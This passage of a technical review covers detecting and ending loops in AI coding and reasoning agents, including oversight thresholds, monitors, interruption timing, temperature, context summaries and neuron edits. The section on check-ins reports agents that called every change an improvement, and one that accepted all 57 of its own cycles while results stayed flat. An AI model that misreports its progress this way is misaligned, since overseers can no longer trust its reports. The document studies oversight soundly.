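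Neglect time also depends on how one measures performance. Olsen and Goodrich describe a robot that is doing well by one measure, its speed towards the target, but is heading into a dead end. In their experiments, people often noticed such problems and stepped in before the robot detected anything wrong. Similarly, if the overseer of the coding agent that keeps editing dates.py measures performance by activity, the agent's neglect time is unlimited, and the formula would allow one person to supervise any number of stuck agents.

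### Four ways to interrupt a person

An agent that asks for help interrupts its supervisor, as does a detector that raises an alarm, and such interruptions can be dangerous. McFarlane (1999), in *Coordinating the Interruption of People in Human-Computer Interaction*, describes a Northwest Airlines crew preparing to leave Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted their pre-flight checklist with new taxiing instructions and a warning about the wind. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

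McFarlane compared four ways of timing an interruption. Thirty-six people played a video game in which they had to catch characters falling from a building. Each round lasted four and a half minutes and included 59 characters to save and 80 short tasks that involved matching shapes or colours. A matching task covered the whole game, which kept running behind it. Every player practised for about an hour and then used all four methods.

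| Method | When the matching task appeared | Main results |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | As soon as it came up | Players did the matching tasks promptly and skipped few, but made the most matching errors and switched tasks most often |
| Negotiated | After a brief flash, whenever the player chose | Players saved the most characters, but left some matching tasks until late or never did them |
| Mediated | When the software counted few falling characters | Neither best nor worst on any measure |
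| Scheduled | Every 25 seconds | Players switched tasks least often, but saved the fewest characters |

The method of interruption could make a large difference. Over two rounds, one player saved 80 of 118 characters without interruptions, 65 with negotiated interruptions, 46 with either immediate or mediated ones, and 39 with scheduled ones. The mediated method might have done better with a less crude measure of how busy the player was.

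*Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (McFarlane, 2002), a longer account of the experiment, concludes that negotiation is the best method overall, unless even small delays matter, in which case immediate interruption is better. The players also preferred negotiation to immediate and scheduled interruption. Their ratings of how well they handle interruptions were not strongly related to their scores, so asking supervisors how many alarms they can handle may not be a good way to set the number.

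Software can also wait for a *breakpoint*, a moment between two parts of a person's task. Iqbal and Bailey (2007), in *Effects of Intelligent Notification Scheduling*, trained statistical models to detect breakpoints and then delayed notifications until one occurred. People were less frustrated and reacted faster than when notifications arrived immediately. The models detected breakpoints reasonably well but distinguished major from minor ones less well.

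Programmers seem to respond in a similar way. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026), a five-day field study, an AI assistant offered unrequested help 229 times. Developers were most receptive just after committing finished code and least receptive just after rejecting one of the AI's edits, when they dismissed 62% of 39 offers. Timing may not fully explain this, because someone who has just turned down an AI's suggestion has another reason to dismiss the next one.

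### What carries over to an interrupted program

Most of these results concern the person who receives the alarms. They suggest that a supervisor of several coding agents should receive only urgent alarms immediately and see routine reports at breakpoints.

Unlike a person, an interrupted agent does not get frustrated, and it resumes with exactly the same context, so it cannot forget its checklist as the flight crew did. But its surroundings may change during the pause, as McFarlane's game kept running behind the matching task. For instance, a held booking can expire, or a colleague can edit the file the agent was working on.

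Waiting for a breakpoint may still make sense with a program, for other reasons. If the overseer stops a coding agent after it has renamed a function in one file but not in the others, the project will not run. Just after a test run, the files are more likely to be consistent and the overseer has a fresh measurement of progress. The experiments on people provide no evidence for this, though. When researchers interrupted Qwen3-8B's mathematical reasoning, letting it finish its paragraph first made little difference.

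Negotiation probably transfers least well to agents. McFarlane's players sometimes put off their matching tasks for a long time even though they knew the tasks were waiting. An agent that does not recognise that it is stuck has even less reason to accept a check-in, so it could postpone one indefinitely if allowed to. A fixed schedule worked badly for the players but suits an agent better because a pause disrupts it so little.

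### Three people, one run and almost no agreement

A schedule determines when an overseer checks on an agent, but the overseer still has to decide whether to step in. *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (Modgil, 2026) tested whether people agree on that decision. Three trained annotators reviewed one 56-action run in which a Claude-based agent struggled for a long stretch before fixing a bug in astropy, an astronomy library.

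The three annotators worked independently, with the same written instructions to treat intervention as the exception. For each action, they could recommend that the agent pause, reflect on alternatives or clarify something it seemed confused about. Individually, they flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions. Six actions received flags from two annotators, and none from all three.

Modgil measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the observed disagreement with the disagreement one would expect by chance:

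α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Pairs of annotators disagreed on whether to flag an action in 27.4% of cases. Placing the same number of flags at random would produce 28.7% disagreement. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.274/0.287, or 0.047 with unrounded figures, far below the 0.667 that Krippendorff tentatively proposed as a minimum. The pairs agreed in almost three-quarters of cases, but mostly because neither annotator had flagged the action.

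The annotators also differed in what they recommended. One suggested clarification for 13 of 15 flagged actions and never recommended a pause. Modgil had to discard one annotator's first attempt, which marked 53 of the 56 actions for clarification, and request a second one with clearer instructions.

Language models were no more reliable as judges. The small model gpt-5.4-mini never recommended an intervention. A Claude model recommended reflection 6 times on one pass through the run and 13 times on another pass with the same settings.

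One run and three people are too few to show how much overseers disagree in general. The calculation also treats flags on neighbouring actions as complete disagreement, although it hardly matters to an overseer whether the interruption comes at action 42 or 43. Since the agent fixed the bug without help, perhaps none of the flagged moments required an interruption.

Still, the result is a good reason to distrust a detector whose accuracy is measured against one person's opinion of when to step in. A better test is to leave a random sample of flagged agents alone, as Wink did in shadow mode, and count how many start making progress again. The drawback is that some of them will waste time.

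### A monitor that could not register recovery

Modgil also tested an automatic monitor that modelled an agent's "frustration" from 0 to 1 and raised an alarm at 0.7 or above. In five runs, frustration reached that level between the 12th and 21st actions and stayed there until the end. The monitor raised alarms on 39% to 83% of actions, depending on the run and the exact rule. The original paper attributed this to the agents, which seemed to grow more frustrated and never recover.

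An erratum withdrew that explanation. None of the monitor's eight rules could lower the frustration score, and the gradual decay that should have lowered it never ran. The score could only rise or stay level whatever the agents did, so the constant alarms are not evidence about the agents. A simple word search found language suggesting recovery in 21 of the 218 steps, but the monitor could not take it into account. The erratum does not affect the annotators' disagreement, because the annotators never saw the monitor's output.

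Developers can check for this fault by running a monitor on the record of an agent that got stuck and then recovered. The alarm should start when the agent gets stuck and stop after it recovers. If the alarm never stops, the monitor cannot distinguish a stuck agent from one that has recovered.

### What to ask for at a check-in

The simplest way to check on an agent is to ask it whether it is making progress, but the answer can mislead. Park and Choi show in detail why. Their agent claimed an improvement in every cycle, although more than half of the cycles brought none.

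One agent edited a website to increase sign-ups. After each change, a simulation the agent could not access counted the sign-ups. In one run, the first three changes removed unnecessary steps and added a clear button, and sign-ups rose from 33 to 104. The agent then added praise from users, an extra email field and a named testimonial, and sign-ups fell to 91. The agent described all six changes as improvements, and all six followed common advice for such websites, so a reader of its reports could not have told where progress stopped.

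Park and Choi tried three ways of deciding whether to keep a change. The table gives the average sign-ups over three runs of six cycles each, starting from 33.3.

| Basis for keeping a change | Highest level reached | Final level |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claim | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| The verdict of a stronger model that read the changes | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| The measured number of sign-ups | 113.0 | 113.0 |

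The last method kept a change only if sign-ups rose, so it could not make results worse. Three runs per method are also too few to be confident of the ranking. The stronger model's mistakes are more informative. It accepted 40% of the changes that brought no improvement and rejected about 38% of those that did. Telling it to be stricter would probably have reduced the first kind of error but increased the second.

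A check-in should collect a progress signal, such as the number of passing tests. The agent's own account is still useful for diagnosis. For example, if the agent reports that the fault must be in dates.py, the overseer knows which assumption to check.

The measurement can also mislead. Park and Choi's simulation rewarded the agent for removing email verification, which would probably also let in fake accounts. One flat measurement also doesn't show that an agent is stuck. Even in the runs guided by measured sign-ups, which ended highest, 56% of the changes brought no improvement. An overseer who stepped in after every such change would have interrupted a productive agent in more than half its cycles.

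Asking the agent whether it is stuck may not help either. Park and Choi describe an agent that ran for six weeks on a commercial website and judged its own work. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero. The agent noticed the stagnation, but its rules counted new analysis as progress, so it recorded the observation as another success and continued. After the operators switched to an external check of real results, the agent moved from analysis to releasing changes in the next cycles. This was a single case without a comparison.

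### How sure an overseer has to be

Even a good measurement leaves some doubt about whether an agent is stuck. How much doubt is acceptable depends on how bad each of the two possible mistakes would be. Let p be the probability that the agent is stuck, given everything the overseer knows. Let Cf be the loss from a needless interruption (a false alarm), and Cm the extra loss from leaving a stuck agent alone instead of interrupting it (a missed case).

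If the overseer interrupts, there is a probability of 1 − p that the interruption was needless, so the expected cost of a mistake is (1 − p) × Cf. If the overseer does nothing, it is p × Cm. Interrupting is better when

p × Cm > (1 − p) × Cf

Adding p × Cf to both sides gives p × (Cf + Cm) > Cf, and therefore

p > Cf / (Cf + Cm)

Suppose a needless interruption wastes 2 minutes and failing to interrupt a stuck agent wastes 30. Interrupting saves time on average when the chance that the agent is stuck exceeds 2/(2 + 30), or 6.25%, so the overseer should sometimes interrupt an agent that is probably fine. If 100 agents each have a 10% chance of being stuck, interrupting all of them wastes, on average, 180 minutes on the 90 that are working normally but saves 300 on the 10 that are stuck.

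The threshold changes a great deal with the circumstances, as these invented cases show:

| Situation | Cf (minutes) | Cm (minutes) | Interrupt above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quick nudge; otherwise the agent would stay stuck for half an hour | 2 | 30 | 6.25% |
| The same nudge, but the overseer will look again in five minutes | 2 | 5 | 29% |
| The same nudge, but it works so rarely that it saves only 6 minutes on average | 2 | 6 | 25% |
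| A restart that would discard 40 minutes of good work | 40 | 30 | 57% |

The second case is common, because an overseer can usually wait and look again. If the next check catches the problem, waiting loses only the time until then, and some agents will recover in the meantime. But if an agent may be about to delete a database, waiting could be extremely harmful, which pushes the threshold close to zero. For a reasoning model, Cf should also include any loss of accuracy that the interruption causes.

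Measuring costs in minutes can be misleading when a person does the checking, because a person's time usually costs more than an agent's. Suppose each check takes $2 of a supervisor's time, and a stuck agent would waste $5 of computing if nobody noticed. The supervisor spends the $2 even when the alarm is correct, so missing a stuck agent costs only $3 more than catching it. A check is therefore worthwhile only when the probability that the agent is stuck exceeds 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. An automatic nudge that costs a few cents could be worthwhile at a much lower probability, so it makes sense to let software nudge the agent on weak evidence and to call a person only on stronger evidence. If that person is already supervising as many agents as possible, a needless alarm also makes another agent wait.

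### Why half the alarms can be false

To use the threshold, an overseer needs to know p, and a detector's accuracy alone does not provide it. Suppose 5% of runs are stuck, close to the 5.2% of trajectories in which Meta's classifiers found loops. A detector has a *sensitivity* of 90%, so it raises an alarm for 90% of stuck runs. Its *specificity* is 95%, so it stays silent for 95% of the others. Out of 10,000 runs:

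- 500 are stuck, and the detector raises an alarm for 450 of them.
- 9,500 are not stuck, and the detector raises an alarm for 475 of them.

Of the 925 alarms, 450 are correct, or about 49%. The detector has a low error rate on each kind of run, but there are so many normal runs that it still raises hundreds of false alarms. If only 1% of runs were stuck, about 15% of the alarms would be correct.

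These figures assume one check per run. If the detector checks each run ten times and its errors are independent, the chance that a normal run passes every check is 0.95¹⁰, or 60%. The other 40% would get at least one false alarm. Even if the detector caught every stuck run, only about 12% of the runs with an alarm would be stuck. In practice, fewer normal runs would be flagged because the errors would not be fully independent: a normal run that triggers one false alarm will often trigger another. But developers should measure specificity over whole runs rather than single checks.

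An alarm that is right 49% of the time justifies a nudge, since the threshold for nudging is only a 6.25% chance that the run is stuck. In the example with one check per run, nudging after every alarm would save 13,500 minutes on the 450 stuck runs and waste 950 minutes on the 475 that aren't stuck. The overseer should leave runs without an alarm alone, because only about 0.6% of them are stuck.

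The same alarm does not justify the restart in the table, which requires a probability above 57% that the agent is stuck. The overseer needs more evidence first, such as a second detector that uses different information. If that detector is equally accurate, makes its errors independently and also raises an alarm, the probability rises from 49% to about 94%. Two detectors that both look for repeated commands would add much less, because an agent waiting for a long build could trigger false alarms in both. Combining a repetition detector with a count of passing tests would be better, though a long build can also delay the tests.

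## What keeps a loop going, and whether randomness or a fresh context ends it

An overseer with good evidence that an agent is looping still has to choose a remedy. Two options take little effort and don't change the model's weights. Raising the temperature makes the agent less likely to pick the same step again, and rewriting the context stops it from reading its own repetitions. How well either works depends on what causes the loop.

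### Which models loop

Pipis, Garg and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on AIME mathematics problems in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025, presented at ICML 2026). They generated 20 answers per problem at each of six temperatures, and counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times.

All nine models looped at temperature 0, where the software always picks the highest-scoring token (*greedy decoding*). In *distillation*, developers train a small student model on text written by a larger teacher model. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a student, looped in 30% of its greedy answers, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop just as rarely, so the difference points to errors in what the student learned.

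Models also tended to loop more on harder problems. The same student model looped on 51% of the hardest problems and 13% of the easiest. The Phi-4 reasoning models were the exception, looping more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then endlessly repeated that they were about to present it. A message telling them they can finish might end this kind of loop.

Under the strict definition of a loop, the teacher's rate was 4%. It rose to 49% when the researchers counted any 10-token sequence that appeared 10 times. They read answers that only this looser rule had flagged, and nearly all were false alarms, such as an answer that used the same formula several times.

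Larger models looped less within each family, but *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) found no clear link between size and looping across a wider range of models. The paper used 700 problems chosen to provoke loops, such as long division to hundreds of digits. Among models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into Qwen, the loop rate fell from 62% at 7 billion parameters to 50% at 32 billion, but in the Qwen3 family it stayed close to 30% at every size. A model's training seems to matter at least as much as its size.

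### A hard step next to an easy repetition

Pipis and colleagues propose two ways that learning errors could cause loops. In the first, the right next step is hard to learn and a useless one is easy.

Suppose that at one point in a proof the teacher takes the right next step with probability 0.7 and restates a known fact with probability 0.3. Restating a fact is easy to imitate. The right step depends on details of the problem, and the student has not learned to distinguish it among n plausible steps. Training rewards the student for giving a high probability to whatever the teacher did, so its best option is to divide the 0.7 equally among the n candidates. With five candidates, the right step gets 0.7/5 = 0.14, less than half the probability of the restatement. Under greedy decoding, the teacher then always takes the right step, while the student always restates the fact. In general, if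 the teacher takes the easy action with probability p, the student also gives it probability p, but gives each hard action only (1 − p)/n.

To test this, Pipis and colleagues trained small models from scratch on a route-finding task. A start point leads to a fork with five paths, one of which ends at the goal. In the training examples, each step moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the fork is hard, because everywhere else there is one way forward. At low temperature, the trained model kept going back and forth between the start and the fork. When the paths were shorter, which makes the right one easier to learn, it looped very little.

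Dividing the scores by a temperature T is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The table shows the calculated effect on a student at the fork, assuming that the student makes a fresh choice on each visit and that every wrong path eventually leads back to the fork.

| Temperature | Returns to the start | Takes a wrong path | Takes the right path | Average visits to the fork until it takes the right path |
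|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% | Never takes it |
| 0.2 | 90% | 8% | 2% | 50 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 42% | 10% | 9.6 |
| 1 | 30% | 56% | 14% | 7.1 |
| 2 | 23% | 62% | 15% | 6.5 |

Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1 ends the loop for most purposes, since the student leaves the fork on 70% of its visits instead of 10%. But when it leaves, it picks the right path only one time in five, because the five paths are equally probable and changing the temperature keeps them so. Even an infinite temperature would only make all six options equally likely, so the student would need six visits on average to pick the right path. The teacher needs an average of 1.4 visits at temperature 1 and a single visit at temperature 0.

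A high temperature also makes the student less reliable on steps it has learned well. At an ordinary point on a path, the student moves forward every time at temperature 0, 70% of the time at 1 and 60% of the time at 2.

This is why Pipis and colleagues call temperature a stopgap. On the harder version of their task, the model's walks at high temperature were still much longer than a perfect learner's would be. On the AIME problems, the OpenThinker students mostly stopped looping at high temperatures but still wrote much longer answers than their teacher.

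### A small error that keeps coming back

The second mechanism does not require a hard step. Suppose four next steps are equally good and the teacher takes each of them 25% of the time. A student that has learned this almost perfectly might assign them 26%, 25%, 25% and 24%. Greedy decoding always takes the first. Pipis and colleagues found that these small errors persist, so the model tends to favour the same option when a similar decision comes up again. If the errors changed at random between visits, the student would favour different steps each time and eventually explore them all.

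They saw a similar pattern when OpenThinker3-1.5B had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. The model correctly worked out that the digits in the even positions must add to 18. It then set the last digit aside but still required the other three even positions to add to 18, which is possible only if the last digit is 0. It noticed the contradiction, started over, and made the same mistake about five more times. The coding agent that keeps concluding that the fault is in dates.py could be stuck in the same way, even if each round of reasoning looks like a new attempt.

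Raising the temperature works much better against this second kind of loop. At temperature 1, the student in the example takes its most likely step 26% of the time, close to the teacher's 25%. In the corresponding route-finding experiment, the model's walks at high temperature closely matched the teacher's in length.

### The same text continued by two models

A looping model has usually written a lot of repetitive text, and either that text or the model itself could be keeping it stuck. Pipis and colleagues separated the two explanations by giving the same text to both the student model and its teacher.

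In one AIME problem, the letters A to L form six random pairs. The letters in each pair are put in alphabetical order to make a two-letter word, and the six words are listed alphabetically. The task is to find the probability that the last word contains G. OpenThinker3-1.5B correctly counted the possible pairings, then kept restating that each word consists of two letters in alphabetical order. It briefly moved on twice before settling into a loop that never ended.

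The researchers cut off the text where this final loop began and had each model continue from there. They generated five greedy continuations per model, plus 50 continuations of 2,000 tokens per model at higher temperatures. They used GPT-5 to check whether each higher-temperature continuation contained at least one of the insights needed for the solution, such as the fact that no pair may consist of two letters from H to L.

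| Continuations from the same text | Student | Teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy, escaped the loop | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Temperature 0.7, contained a key insight | 1 of 50 | 34 of 50 |
| Temperature 1, contained a key insight | 8 of 50 | 32 of 50 |

The teacher's five greedy continuations included only two different texts, so they are not five independent successes. One text reached the correct answer, and the other missed a case but still made progress.

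The teacher escaped, so the repetitive text alone was not enough to trap every model. The student was too unlikely to take the next useful step, and a message saying "stop repeating yourself" would not change that. Randomness could help, but slowly. If 16% of the student's continuations contain an insight at temperature 1, the chance that at least one of ten does is 1 − 0.84¹⁰, or about 83%. At temperature 0.7, that chance is only about 18%. Something would still have to recognise the useful continuation and build on it.

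The test covers only one problem. Because the researchers cut the text at the start of the final loop, the test does not show whether the teacher could have escaped after reading hundreds of repetitions. It also does not rule out that the context affected the student, because the student never received a different one.

Chen and colleagues ran the complementary test, keeping the model the same and changing the context. They took 300 histories from Qwen3-8B's tool-use tasks, each ending just before the model chose its next action. They tested each history with and without the latest completed call and its result. The model repeated that call in 3.3% of samples when the history included it and in 48.8% when it was left out.

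An overseer can combine the two tests. For example, a developer could copy the dates.py agent's trajectory up to the start of its loop and have a stronger model continue from there several times, with a copy of the project's files. If the stronger model soon looks in the settings file, the original model was the obstacle, and handing over the task is a good remedy. If the stronger model also goes back and forth between dates.py and the test, the context may contain a misleading diagnosis, or the test may be broken. Running the original model with the diagnosis removed would help distinguish these two causes.

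### How repetition sustains itself

Pipis and colleagues describe repetition as reinforcing a loop, whatever started it, because the more often a model has repeated a passage, the more confident it becomes in repeating it again.

Duan, Pang and colleagues traced the process inside a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model. They represented each sentence by the average of the model's activations and sorted the sentences into 200 groups, which tended to put sentences with similar meanings together. Before the model began to repeat itself word for word, its sentences were already cycling through the same few groups, so its ideas were recurring while the wording still varied. A detector that compares only the wording therefore detects the loop late.

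The loops usually began when the model could not find a solution but kept trying. Words such as "But" and "Wait", which often begin a new attempt, became unusually frequent. Once verbatim repetition started, the model gave each next token a probability close to 1. In later rounds, its activations at a given word barely changed from one repetition to the next, so letting it continue was unlikely to help.

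Duan, Pang and colleagues attribute looping to *attention*, the mechanism by which a model weights some parts of its context more than others. The model they studied attended mainly to the beginning of the context and to the most recent tokens. When the recent tokens are all repetitions, they get most of the weight, which makes another repetition more likely. In *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence that abnormal attention is a cause of looping and not just a symptom. When they shifted it back towards its normal pattern, the loop rate fell by an average of 9.8 percentage points across five models.

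Raising the temperature has a limited effect on a loop at this stage. If there are only two possible tokens and one has a 99.9% probability at temperature 1, doubling the temperature lowers that probability only to about 97%. Duan, Pang and colleagues found that more randomness made loops less frequent, but some loops of repeated digits persisted even at temperature 1. So it makes sense to intervene before the wording starts to repeat.

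They tried to predict such loops from the model's activations. A simple classifier gives each sentence i a score xᵢ, which is higher when the activations resemble those in a loop. The detector then keeps a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here r is the average score in normal reasoning. One unusual sentence raises the total only briefly, but a series keeps raising it. The detector predicts a loop when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, it predicted 64% to 76% of the loops, on average 36 to 51 sentences before the repetition began.

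The detector also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of normal answers. If only 5% of answers loop, and a detector catches 76% of them with a false-alarm rate of 28%, about one in eight of its alarms is correct. That level of accuracy could justify raising the temperature slightly, but not restarting.

### An early warning from terminal agents

Agents that work through a command line can give a similar warning. Duan, Shieh and colleagues, in *A Research Note on Looping Dynamics in Terminal Agents*, measured the *entropy* of agents' actions, which describes how uncertain the choice is. If an agent has several possible actions with probabilities pᵢ, the entropy is

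H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

With four equally likely actions, the entropy is 2 bits. If one action has a 97% probability and the other three have 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. The note calculates entropy from the probabilities of the tokens that make up each action, so an overseer needs access to those probabilities.

In runs that looped, the entropy began to fall gradually below the level in non-looping runs tens to hundreds of turns before the first repetition. To detect this during a run, the researchers used the Mann–Whitney U test to compare the agent's most recent actions with a baseline from non-looping runs. The test ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank lower. The warning therefore depends on a sustained shift rather than a single confident action.

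Falling entropy is a reason to look more closely only when no new tests are passing, because an agent's entropy will also be low when it has found the right command.

Before a loop, reasoning models produced more words of hesitation, while terminal agents became more certain. These two early warnings can both hold because the first concerns words within the reasoning and the second concerns whole actions. An agent could hesitate at length in its reasoning and still choose the same command every time.

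### Raising the temperature or summarising the context

Duan, Shieh and colleagues then tried two ways to prevent the loops. One was *adaptive temperature*, which adjusts the randomness during the run. The other was to replace the agent's history with a summary.

| Model | Loop rate without intervention | With adaptive temperature | With summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klear-8B-SFT | 26.7% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
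| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 13.7% | 8.2% | 9.6% |

Adaptive temperature was the better method for preventing loops in both models, but its effect was limited. It removed about one loop in seven in the smaller model and about two in five in the larger one.

Counting task success reverses the ranking of the two methods. Duan, Shieh and colleagues consider summarisation more stable because it preserves accuracy better in strong models. This is plausible because a higher temperature adds randomness to good decisions as well as bad ones, while a good summary can remove the repetition without making the agent's choices less precise.

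But summaries can also cause loops. When Chen and colleagues had Qwen3-8B summarise its history whenever it exceeded about 4,000 tokens, its loop rate almost doubled, and its task success fell from 31.7% to 25.1%. Summarising at about 2,000 tokens raised the loop rate further, to 64.7%. The loop rate was still between 52% and 63% when the summary included an explicit list of past actions, so the agent probably wasn't looping only because it lacked a record of what it had done, as in the earlier test. In a quarter of all runs with summaries, the agent repeated a call that was still in its context word for word. Its failure to use information it had is a reason to consider training the model.

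Stronger models have the same problem, though it does them less damage. *Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu et al., 2026) tested seven models on 1,514 data-analysis tasks, with and without a short working memory that replaced the full history after every step. The working memory led to more repeated actions in all three of the paper's model groups, including the one with GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It changed average accuracy by at most two percentage points but raised the cost per task by 22% to 77%. In one case, GPT-5.5 normally found the answer in five to seven calls. With the working memory, it recorded the same answer by the ninth call, then kept verifying it for about 300 more actions.

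These results may be consistent with the research note. Chen and colleagues and Sourati and colleagues shortened the history routinely, whether or not a run was going well. An agent about to loop has less to lose from a summary, because much of its recent history may be repetitive. This favours summarising in response to a warning over summarising at fixed intervals, at least while the full history still fits in the context.

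### What a fresh context has to change

An overseer can also remove only the failed step and let the agent try again. *Feedback That Backfires* tested this with six very small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). It first measured how a record of a failed call affects a model's next choice among four candidate actions. The probability of choosing the failed call rose from 6% before the attempt to 54% after the model had read the call and its error message.

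About 83% of the increase came from having the text of the call in the context, where the model could copy it. The error message was a smaller factor, since most of the increase remained when the researcher replaced it with a neutral acknowledgement that did not reveal whether the call had worked. Adding an instruction not to repeat the call did not help, perhaps because the call's text was still in the context.

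Deleting the failed call from the context produced the most repetition of all the methods tested, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats and no improvement in task success. The deletion restored the context in which the model had chosen the failed call, and with greedy decoding, the same model produces the same call from the same context. This explanation also fits the much larger Qwen3-8B, which often repeated a call when the record of it was missing. A higher temperature would allow a different choice, but the failed call would still be as likely as it was the first time.

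Replacing the call with a description of what went wrong worked better, removing 76% of the increase and eliminating exact repeats under greedy decoding. For the dates.py agent, the harness could replace the twenty failed attempts with a short note that edits to the date parser had left the same error in place. The context would still record that this approach had failed but would no longer contain twenty examples of it for the agent to copy.

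Keeping only the most recent turns is simpler, and it can work when the older ones are not needed. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, a 2025 paper on long tasks, Gemma3 12B performed better with a shorter window because it saw fewer of its own past errors. But each step of that task depended only on the current state. A coding agent whose window no longer includes its first reading of a settings file may need to read the file again, and may fail to do so.

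New observations can also change an agent's context. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), agents whose observations contained random errors fell into fewer action loops, and conditions with fewer loops had higher success rates. This suggests that a new observation can break a loop without any change in temperature. Giving a coding agent false test results would be a bad idea, but the harness for the dates.py agent could run a different test or print the settings the program actually loads. Either would change the context and might also reveal the fault.

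## Editing neurons and retraining tokens to stop repetition

An overseer has to raise the temperature or rewrite the context each time a run needs it, whereas a lasting change to the weights could stop a model from looping in all later runs. In 2026, researchers at EdgeRunner AI tried to make such a change by editing selected neurons, while the company Liquid AI retrained models at the exact tokens where their loops began. Both methods removed much of the repetition, but many answers still didn't end.

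### Lists that Gemma 4 does not finish

Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, studied four open models from Google's Gemma 4 family: E2B, E4B, 26B and 31B. When asked for a long factual list, these models often start well and then get stuck in a loop. E2B, the smallest, was asked to list the 88 constellations alphabetically. In one run, most of its first 47 entries were correct, and the other 41 were all "Volans". It looped in seven of eight runs of this prompt when it answered without reasoning first.

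The 31B model looped on the episodes of the television series *The Wire* in five of eight runs when it reasoned before answering and in none when it didn't. In a typical loop, it repeated a short phrase about one episode title until it reached the token limit.

The researchers counted an answer as looping if it ended with the same sequence of 5 to 40 tokens at least three times in a row, or if at least four consecutive lines had the same content. They compared this detector with human judgements of 81 answers. It found 82% of the repetitive answers, and 88% of the answers it flagged were repetitive. An answer that passed could still be incomplete or wrong.

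### Repetition penalties and their side effects

The simplest remedy is a repetition penalty. *Gauge dependence and structured-output corruption in sign-branched repetition penalties* (Hollows, 2026) examines the most common version, which divides a repeated token's score by a number θ if the score is positive and multiplies it by θ if it is negative. With θ = 1.3, a score of 10 becomes 7.7 and a score of −10 becomes −13.

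The effect of this penalty depends on the actual values of a model's scores, while the probabilities depend only on the differences between them. Suppose a repeated token leads a new one by one point. If their scores are 10 and 9, the penalty lowers the repeated token to 7.7 and the new one wins. If they are 1 and 0, the repeated token falls only to 0.77 and still wins. The same setting can therefore be too strong for one model and too weak for another.

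The penalty also can't distinguish a loop from necessary repetition. JSON, a common format for structured data, repeats the same quotation marks, commas and brackets throughout. In Hollows, a coding model produced JSON for 200 real specifications. Without a penalty, 97% of the results were valid, compared with 95.5% at θ = 1.1 and 23% at θ = 1.3.

Lazaridis and colleagues saw similar damage when E4B wrote a long Rust program. All 30 attempts were sound with a penalty of 1.15, but with 1.3, at least 20 contained invented code, such as "writable!" in place of "writeln!", a real command the program had already used. The 31B model wrote clean code at both settings.

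A mild penalty, however, may not end a loop. Chen and Wang (2026) explain why in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?* Before choosing a token, the software often discards unlikely ones, commonly keeping only the most probable tokens that together reach 90%. Once a loop's next token reaches 90% by itself, it is the only candidate left, and the model cannot leave the loop at that point. Subtracting 1 from the token's score raises this threshold only to about 96%. In ten of the eleven models they tested, 77% to 100% of repeated passages stayed locked under such a penalty.

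A penalty that grows as the repetition continues can stop a model from repeating itself. The DRY ("don't repeat yourself") penalty applies only to a token that would extend a repeat of a passage already in the context, and it grows exponentially with the length of the match. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Weidmann, Roush and colleagues (2026) found that DRY reduced the share of tokens extending such repeats by 47% and left a 70-billion-parameter model's scores in mathematics and general knowledge almost unchanged.

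Chen and Wang, who mostly used much smaller models, found that DRY lowered accuracy in mathematics by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points. Calculations often reuse expressions, which DRY penalises. When users asked the models to repeat text word for word, the success rate fell from above 90% to about 10%. Chen and Wang's alternative penalty grows with the number of repetitions instead of their length. It kept the normal accuracy in mathematics, and only one of 1,800 structured answers looped until the limit. But it recovered only about half of what DRY had lost in a copying test, so it still interferes with some legitimate repetition.

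### Finding neurons that promote a loop

A language model processes each token through a series of layers, each containing thousands of neurons. A neuron computes one number, its activation, and multiplies a fixed list of weights by it. The model adds the result to its running calculation. Lazaridis and colleagues changed only this list of weights, so an edited neuron still responds to the same inputs but affects the output differently.

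They looked for suitable neurons in four steps:

1. They recorded a run in which the model looped.
2. They switched off parts of one layer at a time and measured how the probability of the loop's next token changed.
3. They scored every neuron in a promising layer.
4. They edited the neurons with the most extreme scores and generated complete answers to see whether the loops stopped.

The score in step 3 is

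score = −Σ a × g

where a is the neuron's activation at one position in the text, and g is the rate at which the logarithm of the loop token's probability rises with that activation. The sum covers all the positions examined. The score estimates how much this logarithm would change without the neuron. If a is 2 and g is 0.1 at a single position, the score is −0.2, so removing the neuron would lower the token's probability by about 18%. A negative score indicates a neuron that promotes the loop, and a positive score one that restrains it.

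The complete answers in step 4 were essential. In one loop, E2B gave a 99.997% probability to "Scor", the beginning of a constellation's name. Switching off the neurons in layer 13 reduced this to 1.7%, and switching off those in layer 15 reduced it to 0.2%. Yet removing loop-promoting neurons from layer 15 was worse than doing nothing, because the model settled on a different constellation.

The most useful neuron to edit was in layer 10. Removing it changed the probability of "Scor" by less than 0.01 percentage points, so the researchers found it only by trying edits in every layer from 8 to 20. They think its small effect accumulates over hundreds of tokens and leads the model into the loop.

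### Zeroing, amplifying and inverting a neuron

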